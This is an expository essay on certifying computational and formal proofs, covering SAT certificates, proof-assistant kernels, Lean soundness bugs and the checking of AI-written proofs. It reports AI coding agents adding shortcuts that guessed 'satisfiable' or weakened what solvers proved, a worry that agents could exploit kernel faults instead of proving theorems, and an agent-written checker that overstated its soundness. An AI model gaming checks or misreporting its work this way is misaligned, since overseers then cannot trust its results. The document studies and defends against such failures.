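The best-known large certificate proves that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some Pythagorean triple will have a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether this was true. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved it in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* by showing that even the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be coloured without producing a single-coloured triple.

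The formula has one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ prevents an all-blue triple, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ prevents an all-red one. A cluster with 800 cores solved the problem in about two days. The DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a compressed file of 68 gigabytes that anyone could use to rebuild it.

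Like most computations of this size, it used *cube-and-conquer*. A program splits the problem into many cases by fixing the values of some variables, and solvers refute the cases in parallel. The certificate has two parts, a refutation of each case and a proof that the cases cover every possibility. Without the second part, the solvers might have refuted every listed case while a solution existed in an unlisted one.

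*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result with a checker verified in Coq. This required solving the problem again, split into a million cases. Solving took 508 processor-days, converting the proofs to a format with hints took 871, and running the verified checker took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The converted proofs filled 389 terabytes. Confirming that the cases covered every possibility took 12 minutes. This checker predates LRAT and the fast programs in the table.

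The empty hexagon problem shows how much the tools have improved since. Any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) proved this by splitting the problem into 312,418 cases, which took about 17,300 processor-hours. An arrangement of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known, so 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one. The LRAT proofs came to 180 terabytes and were never stored. Instead, the solver CaDiCaL sent each proof to the checker cake_lpr, which checked it on another core as it arrived and kept up easily.

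Szeider solved the problem again in 2026, using lrat-catcher in place of cake_lpr, and streamed 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean without writing them to disk. The soundness theorem for streaming holds for any stream of data, so a garbled stream can only make the check fail. The only additional code that must be trusted is the 171 lines that read the incoming bytes. Szeider estimates that checking took about 21% as much processor time as solving.

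### What a discarded certificate is worth

After a streamed check, later readers have the formula, the software and a report that every check succeeded, but not the certificate. Like people who hear that Weis's factorization took ten days, they have to rely on testimony about a computation, although they can repeat this one.

Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) reran the hexagon computation for *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, which took 25,876 processor-hours, about three years on one processor. They didn't keep the certificates, so a sceptical reader has to repeat the computation. With a stored certificate, the reader would only have to check it. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without showing the certificate, could in principle make both the rerun and that check unnecessary.

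Szeider's run shows why losing the proof can matter. In Lean, each streamed check adds an axiom stating that the check of a particular stream succeeded. The version of the tool that Szeider used gave the stream the same name in every import, so Lean ended up with many contradictory axioms about the contents of a single stream. Anyone can prove anything from contradictory axioms, so Szeider does not claim the hexagon theorem from this run. A later version names each stream separately, but because the 174 terabytes no longer exist, applying it would mean solving the whole problem again instead of just rerunning the checker.

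Stored certificates can become unavailable, though. In August 2026 the page for the Pythagorean triples project was still online, but its link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead. The best evidence for the hexagon result is now that three groups have refuted the cases on different machines, twice with cake_lpr and once with Lean's checker, and none found a case that failed. But all three used essentially the same translation of the problem into clauses, so repeating the check can't reveal a mistake in the translation.

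### The wrong formula

A certificate of unsatisfiability proves that a formula has no solution, which settles a question about Pythagorean triples or hexagons only if the formula encodes that question correctly. Suppose a bug in the program that writes the triples formula adds the clauses x₃ and ¬x₃. These clauses contradict each other, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver would return a correct proof and the checker would rightly accept it, but the proof would show nothing about Pythagorean triples. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* states its result on the condition "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, Coq proofs later covered the encoding too.

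A reader can check the translation for triples by eye. The hexagon is harder, because points have infinitely many possible positions and a formula has only finitely many variables. Heule and Scheucher therefore leave out the coordinates. They number the points from left to right, and for every three points a variable records whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. Other variables record which triangles are empty. For example, if a, i, b and c stand in that order from left to right and c lies above the line ab, then i is inside the triangle abc exactly when it lies above ab and below ac.

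Heule and Scheucher call their starting formula the "trusted encoding" because they give no machine-checked proof that it correctly represents the problem about points. They justify it with an argument for human readers. Subercaseaux and colleagues write that this argument was only sketched, relied heavily on intuition and left several gaps. Solving the formula directly would have taken an estimated 1,000 processor-years. Heule and Scheucher cut this to about two with a series of improvements, which they certified with further proofs.

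Proofs in Lean connected the geometric problem to the formula given to the SAT solver. For example, one showed that the above-and-below test for triangles agrees with the ordinary geometric definition. Another showed that any arrangement of points can be transformed to meet the formula's assumptions about order without gaining or losing an empty hexagon. The empty hexagon result held up. Lean also produced the formula that went to the solver, so a mistake in the encoding would have caused a proof to fail.

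They only had to prove that if 30 points without an empty hexagon existed, the formula would have a solution. An unsatisfiable formula then rules out such points. The converse can fail, because some combinations of "above" and "below" fit no real set of points. So for a smaller number of points, a "satisfiable" answer would not prove that a set without an empty hexagon exists, and someone would still have to find actual coordinates.

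A person still has to check the Lean version of the theorem by reading it, and trust the code that recorded cake_lpr's verdicts as an axiom in Lean. For five other problems, Szeider removes the need to trust such code by having Lean itself check the certificates against the formula that the Lean encoder produced. One of these problems concerns the smallest sets of queens that attack every square of a chessboard. Rostami and Bright had used SAT solvers to find 371 essentially different arrangements for the 16 × 16 board, and Szeider's theorem confirms that number. A standard online encyclopedia of number sequences had given 43, and still did in August 2026.

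### AI agents as authors of solvers

The trusted base doesn't include the solver, so an accepted answer is equally trustworthy whoever wrote the solver. This made SAT a natural early field for letting AI agents write complicated software. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of C and C++.

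The agents started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one model planned changes and another edited the code. The new version first had to compile and run correctly on 115 small formulas, then solve a larger set of past competition problems with known answers. An independent program tested every "satisfiable" answer against the formula, and a DRAT checker tested the proof of every "unsatisfiable" one. Only versions with no failures went on to a speed test on 400 formulas, spread over 800 processors, and the results guided the next cycle.

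After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the best solvers on the 2025 competition formulas, which had not been used in the process. The top version solved 347, and the winner of that year's competition solved 334 on the same machines. The official counts were slightly lower because the competition's hardware was slower. Yu and colleagues describe the competition winners as human-designed, but according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), the developers of the 2025 winner had also used language models to improve it.

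The gate was needed because, over the whole process, 11 versions crashed on some formulas and four failed the checks on their answers or proofs. Another nine were correct but much slower. Yu and colleagues had also tried 20 cycles without the fixed rules they normally gave the agents at the start. These rules required a DRAT proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and forbade solvers to guess. Without them, seven cycles failed outright and eight produced much worse solvers. Some agents added shortcuts that stopped early and predicted "satisfiable". Others accidentally weakened what the solver had to prove. The external checks caught these versions, so the errors wasted work but none were accepted. The trial was small and preliminary, and it is better evidence about efficiency than about safety.

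SATLUTION's agents could also propose changes to the rules, including the tests that come before evaluation. Yu and colleagues wrote the evaluation program by hand and took the DRAT checker from elsewhere. This separation matters more than the wording of any rule, because an agent that could edit the checker would itself have to be trusted. The researchers also withheld the competition score from the agents until after cycle 33, because they feared the agents would find tricks to raise it without making the solvers better.

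Producing certificates is much harder for an agent that has no existing proof code to build on. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent write a solver without any human-written code. The solver handles SMT, an extension of SAT in which formulas can also include statements such as "a equals b". It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, nearly as many as the best existing solvers, z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494). But when Janota and Olšák asked for a Lean proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer, the proofs succeeded for only 285 of 4,169 problems.

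Most of the other attempts failed because Lean's automatic tools gave up or ran out of time, and Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proof. The missing proofs therefore don't suggest that the answers are wrong. But for those problems, users have only testing to rely on, mainly comparison with an established solver on random formulas. Such tests had found errors during development, including false "unsatisfiable" answers. The agent could often repair invalid proofs, but it had trouble working out which steps of the search the proof needed. Janota and Olšák eventually wrote one example proof by hand for it to copy.

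The 285 successes also depend on a translation that Lean does not check. The solver writes the problem's assumptions as axioms in the Lean file, and Lean proves a contradiction from them and checks the proof. But the agent's own code translates the problem, so an error there could produce a valid proof about a different problem. A DRAT checker avoids this by reading the original formula.

Green and colleagues had more success with proofs in 2026, using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and proof formats designed for SAT. They took more than 31,000 formulas from the SAT community's benchmark database, which groups them into 189 families by origin, and had agents write a separate solver from scratch for each family, at an average cost of $37. Many of these solvers rely on a single fact about their family. One recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by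 showing that there are more rooks than rows. On average, the new solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four competition-winning solvers on the same family, or five times as fast when the time to check the proofs was included. In one family, including that time changed the result from 917 times faster to more than three times slower, because the agent had found proofs that were quick to write but slow to check.

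A certificate also can't show that a solver works well in general. An agent could store the answers to its test formulas, with their proofs, and a checker would rightly accept every one. Green and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of each family from the agents. They also read every run and repeated the seven that had broken the rules of the task.

Passing a gate also does not guarantee correct answers on formulas outside it. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both stages ever gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas, but users will supply other formulas. Green and colleagues ran the best solver for each family on the formulas of all the other families. Most solvers quickly answered "unknown", as they should, but in seven of the roughly 35,500 pairings the solver gave an answer that the checker rejected. Checking every certificate would have caught all seven. However,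 Green and colleagues note that many systems that rely on SAT solvers run them without producing proofs and trust the answers.

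## Proof assistants built around a small kernel

SAT certificates use only a few kinds of step, so a short program can check them. Most mathematics needs more, such as definitions, infinite sets and proofs by induction. To check that kind of argument by machine, people use a *proof assistant*, a program in which they write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. The proofs can come from a person, a search program or an AI model. In many proof assistants, a statement counts as a theorem only after one small part of the program, the *kernel*, has checked its proof, so users don't have to trust the rest. Robin Milner introduced this design in the 1970s. In 2026 AI models began to find faults in the kernels.

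### Theorems that only the rules can create

Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with Stanford LCF, Milner's first system, which dates from 1972. The system kept every proof in memory, which limited the size of proofs, and users couldn't easily add their own proof commands. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that dozens of researchers shared the computer, which could address little more than a megabyte.

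Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, discarded each step of a proof after performing it and kept only the theorem. Gordon compares this to a lecturer who wipes a small blackboard to make room for the next steps. Without a stored proof, the system needed another way to tell a proved statement from an invented one, and Milner designed a programming language, ML, partly for this purpose. ML lets a programmer define an *abstract type*, a kind of value that only certain functions can create, and rejects any program that tries to create one in another way. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, so only the axioms and inference rules of the logic can create theorems.

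A toy kernel shows how this works. Its logic has only one connective, →, meaning "if … then". A theorem has the form Γ ⊢ A, where A is a statement and Γ lists the assumptions it depends on. The kernel has three functions:

- *assume* takes any statement A and returns A ⊢ A.
- *apply* takes two theorems, Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A, and returns Γ, Δ ⊢ B. It fails if the two As differ.
- *discharge* takes a statement A and a theorem Γ ⊢ B. It removes A from the assumptions and returns the theorem A → B.

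Six calls prove that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r:

| Step | Call | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assume p → q | p → q ⊢ p → q |
| 2 | assume q → r | q → r ⊢ q → r |
| 3 | assume p | p ⊢ p |
| 4 | apply 1 to 3 | p → q, p ⊢ q |
| 5 | apply 2 to 4 | p → q, q → r, p ⊢ r |
| 6 | discharge p from 5 | p → q, q → r ⊢ p → r |

Making such calls by hand is tedious for a long proof, so users write programs, called *tactics*, that choose the calls. A tactic may be badly written, or it may use a language model to choose what to try next. If it tries to apply step 2 to step 3, the call fails, because step 2 needs q and step 3 supplies p. If it stops after step 5, it returns a theorem that still has p among its assumptions. That theorem is true, but it isn't the one the user wanted. So a bad tactic can waste time or prove the wrong theorem, but it can't produce a false one.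 The user only has to compare the result with the goal.

A mistake in the kernel is far more serious. If *discharge* removed all the assumptions instead of one, discharging s → s from the theorem p ⊢ p would return (s → s) → p with no assumptions. Two correct calls prove s → s (assume s, then discharge it), and applying (s → s) → p to that theorem gives p. Since p can be any statement, this faulty rule makes everything provable.

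The HOL system, which grew out of LCF, once had a comparable fault in its rules for definitions. Gordon writes that the rules seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction. For example, a user could define a constant c as the statement "any two elements of type α are equal", where α stands for any type. The statement is true for a type with one element and false for a type with two. But c carried no record of which type α stood for, so the system could prove that c was both true and false. The developers added conditions to the rules, and Andrew Pitts then wrote an informal proof that the new rules could not introduce a contradiction.

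Substitution is another weak point. The statement "some number x differs from y" is true for every y. If a kernel carelessly replaces y with x, it gets "some number x differs from x", which is false. In an email exchange between Schmalz, Paulson and Mark, Mark estimated that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had had trouble with such operations at some point, and Paulson remarked that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or wrong axioms.

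A kernel also has to be short enough for people to read. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, a prover whose code was for a time longer than all the proofs it had checked. Moore said that anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the prover's code.

### Proof terms and the de Bruijn criterion

An LCF system keeps no record of a proof for a sceptic to check later. The sceptic can rerun the proof but still has to trust the kernel that runs it, as with the SAT certificates that researchers streamed and never stored. Lean and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) instead build a complete record of each proof, called a *proof term*, and pass it to the kernel. Another program can check the same record later.

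In these systems a proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The theorem from the table then has a very short proof term:

`fun f g x => g (f x)`

Here f is a proof of p → q, g is a proof of q → r and x is a proof of p. The checker works from the inside out. Since f turns proofs of p into proofs of q, f x is a proof of q, and g (f x) is a proof of r. The whole function therefore turns a proof of p into a proof of r, which makes it a proof of p → r. If a producer sends g x instead, the checker rejects it, because g takes a proof of q and x is a proof of p.

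Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small independent program can check its proofs. The attraction, according to Paulson, is that people who completely distrust a proof can write their own checker, and then have to trust only that program and the logic. According to Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, LCF kernels and proof-term checkers share a central idea: they let untrusted programs search for proofs on top of a tiny trusted base.

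Lean's logic is a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated ordinary set theory into this kind of calculus. Werner also translated one version of the calculus back into set theory, after adding assumptions that very large infinite sets exist. Mathematicians who accept those assumptions therefore have good reason to believe the logic is consistent, although a program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

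### Axioms and native evaluation

Lean can list the axioms on which a theorem depends. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes related objects equal when a user groups them into classes. If a user writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, it appears in the list as an extra axiom.

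Calculations can add axioms too. Lean's kernel calculates slowly, so a user can have Lean compile the calculation and run the compiled code at full speed, which is called *native evaluation*. Lean then records the result as an axiom. Szeider's SAT checker relies on this method.

The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the starting position is extremely large, the function's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the piece was empty by ordinary reasoning, and that it was not empty by native evaluation, which runs the compiled code. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and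 Lean marked the proof as checked.

The kernel had worked correctly, but it had been given a false axiom. Listing the theorem's axioms would have shown the extra one from native evaluation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

Reading proofs to catch such tricks has become impractical. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

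According to the manual, the check marks in the editor are sufficient for everyday work. For stronger assurance, users can list the axioms, then recheck the compiled proof, and finally run `comparator`, ideally together with external checkers. `comparator` tests whether the submitted proof establishes a statement that the user supplied separately, but not whether that statement means what the user intended.

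### Two faults and a false disproof

In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in the Lean kernel that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) played down the danger because the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already interfere in cruder ways, and because `comparator` was not affected.

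On 25 July, three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, accepted it.

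The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated faults. The Lean kernel dropped one part of certain data type definitions without checking it. Nanoda checked that part, but the copy used was a week out of date and failed to check something else. The proof's error was in the part that the kernel skipped, in a form that the old nanoda accepted. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, but the proof bypassed it by using metaprogramming, Lean's facility for writing programs that build proofs.

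On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, and a corrected version of Lean is dated the same day. This time `comparator` alone gave no protection. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well, because nanoda's developer had fixed the other fault only a week earlier.

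De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed a separate fault in each. That reasoning is strongest for accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit different faults in both kernels. Someone looking for both faults can build a proof that exploits them. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda.

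The second kernel also has to be different enough from the first to avoid sharing its faults. A checker called lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because its author, Mario Carneiro, had carried over the official method for handling these data types. Carneiro was also proving lean4lean correct, but the proof had not reached that part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault.

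The July faults worried people who use AI to write proofs, because an agent might find it easier to exploit a fault than to prove a hard theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) considers this concern theoretical so far. He had seen no agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. This is one expert's experience of attempts that came to light, and it is weak evidence about agents trained under pressure to produce accepted proofs.

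### The dispute over stored proofs

Paulson, who worked on LCF in the 1980s and later developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the false disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that stored proofs add a burden without adding safety. Supporters value stored proofs because an independent program can check them, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda had also accepted the false proof.

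Paulson also blames the size of the kernel. The fault was in the Lean kernel's built-in rules for defining data types, and several bugs in Rocq came from similar built-in rules for recursive functions. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL have much smaller sets of basic rules and derive the rest from them, outside the kernel.

Suppose a user of a proof assistant defines f by the equation f(n) = f(n) + 1. If the kernel accepts the equation, subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. A system with built-in recursion therefore needs a test that rejects bad equations, and a mistake in that test can make the system inconsistent. A system that derives recursion must first prove that a function satisfying the equation exists. No such function exists, so the proof fails even if the program that tries to construct it has a mistake. Paulson, borrowing a phrase from Bertrand Russell, calls postulating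 rules for recursion "theft" and deriving them "honest toil".

De Moura's postmortem came out two days after Paulson's article and does not mention it, but part of it serves as a reply. De Moura rejects proposals to prevent such attacks by restricting metaprogramming, because an attacker could also write compiled proof files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel must therefore reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process, and proof terms make that possible. A stored proof is plain data, so a checker can read it on another machine without running any of the producer's code. In an LCF system, tactics run in the same program as the kernel, and the system relies on the programming language to keep them apart. This protects well against careless tactics but less well against a program that deliberately attacks the computer it runs on.

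Later findings weaken Paulson's claim about independent checkers. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one. But these mistakes turned up in a deliberate search, not because a second checker rejected a false theorem that somebody had believed. The findings show that a second checker can help, but not how often it does in practice.

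Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel is harder to answer, but it is separate from the argument about stored proofs. In August Breitner published a tool that builds any of Lean's data types out of five basic ones and proves that the results follow the expected rules. Paulson recommends this kind of derivation, and the tool does it in a system that stores proofs. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify its logic so that kernels are easier to write. For people mainly concerned with soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

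### Several kernels, side by side

In October, Lean's developers added a command that exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, which limits what the checked code can do to the rest of the computer. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command's strictest mode, `--paranoid`, which runs four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer without warning.

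The developers also run a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 checkers in December. People have written them in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and even the typesetting language TeX. In the November round, the main tests were 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, including Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, with nearly 300,000 theorems. A checker may also decline a proof that uses features it doesn't support. The ranking counts wrongly accepted proofs first, because these are the soundness errors. The kernels that ship with Lean did as follows:

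| Kernel | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Tests declined | Processor time on Mathlib | Correctness proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min | no |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min | no |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 min | in progress |
| con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min | yes |
| con-ron | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min | yes, through con-leche |

Passing 97 tests doesn't prove a checker sound, because the next invalid proof may exploit a fault that none of them covers. The official kernel now rejects the Collatz trick, but no test had exposed the fault behind it before July. Developers' claims don't prove soundness either. An AI agent wrote all of one of the 36 checkers, in a programming language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the invalid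 proofs.

### A kernel with a consistency proof

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro's work on lean4lean aimed at this but wasn't finished, so on 30 July Breitner asked Claude to try something less ambitious. The new checker would justify each step with a proof in set theory, using a small LCF-style kernel inside the program. If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it would also prove that both denoted the same set. This would have made the checker a certifying algorithm. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but building the proofs made it too slow, and Breitner gave it up.

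The next attempt, con-leche, has a single proof of consistency that covers all inputs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets every Lean type as a set and every term of that type as a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and its terms are its proofs. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of it, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

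This means that con-leche can't have a programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and that Lean's logic can't contain a contradiction that con-leche would let through. The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, and the checker declines some. The proof didn't make the checker slow. De Moura reports that on all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

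The trusted base is smaller than before, but it still includes the assumption that the set theory used in the consistency proof is itself consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, even though faults in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. Other kernels can check the proof too. The Arena's tests include an export of con-leche's own development, and nanoda accepts it.

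The proof is also about con-leche's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and on its runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and large numbers. In the Trail of Bits example, compiled code disagreed with the definition it was meant to implement.

To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, was then used to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same fault, so a false theorem is unlikely to pass both checkers. Con-ron requires trust in Aeneas as well, because a proof about a Rust program doesn't establish much if the tool misrepresents the program. Like the C translator that Noschinski and colleagues relied on, Aeneas is not covered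 by the proof itself.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels were soon used to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code and kept a public log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.

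The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types. The newest con-leche did support that type. Lean4lean at first reached its step limit in five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither result counted against the proof, because a checker that declines or runs out of steps has not found an error.

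A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in the proof. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted it. They all read the export, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib.

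Some people had concluded from the July fault that Lean checks meant little. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the week before the release, rejects both that view and the view that Lean code is always right. It advises running further tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

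As projects grow, the tests may soon become harder to run. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for repeating the comparison and the kernel checks. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting whole proofs does not scale to the largest projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

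## Theorems written by AI and what they state

Even after a kernel has verified a proof, a person has to determine which theorem it proves. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), for example, an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers then compared the formal statements with their original results. This is manageable for one paper, but in October 2026 mathematicians suddenly had hundreds to go through.

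On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers that an internal model had produced on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. The rest are general proofs, and certificates are especially useful for these because a reader can't test them by examining a single object.

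OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a procedure for revising the papers, and the company withdrew three of them a day after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, fourteen more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

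None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code protects papers from mistakes, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. More than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without it.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena suggests that anyone who reads that a theorem "is checked in Lean" ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement using only accepted axioms, and whether several kernels accept the proof.

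### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives this Lean version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The Lean statement is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". But in Lean the natural numbers include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it without an error because the code only defines the statement and doesn't assert that it is true. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and eventually find out why.

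A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice than one that makes it false. Suppose someone repairs the statement by requiring a and b to be positive, but types `a < 0` instead of `a > 0`. No natural number is less than 0, so the condition never holds and the statement is vacuously true. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the theorem could still be named after Fermat. A proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is true, but not that it is as strong as the one the reader has in mind.

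Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but smaller result. Readers have a certificate for the corollary but only a written argument for the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise. Xena's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail.

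### Thousands of lines of definitions

A reader can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute because it uses only whole numbers and powers. Other theorems rest on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition changes what the theorem means.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how long the chain can get. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. All finite groups break down into finite simple groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean proof of 43.1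 million lines in 24 days.

The final statement is only a few lines long, but it refers to every group on the list by name. The file containing it draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. As of November, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

| Theorem | Lean proof | Lines behind the statement, beyond Mathlib |
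|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 2 |
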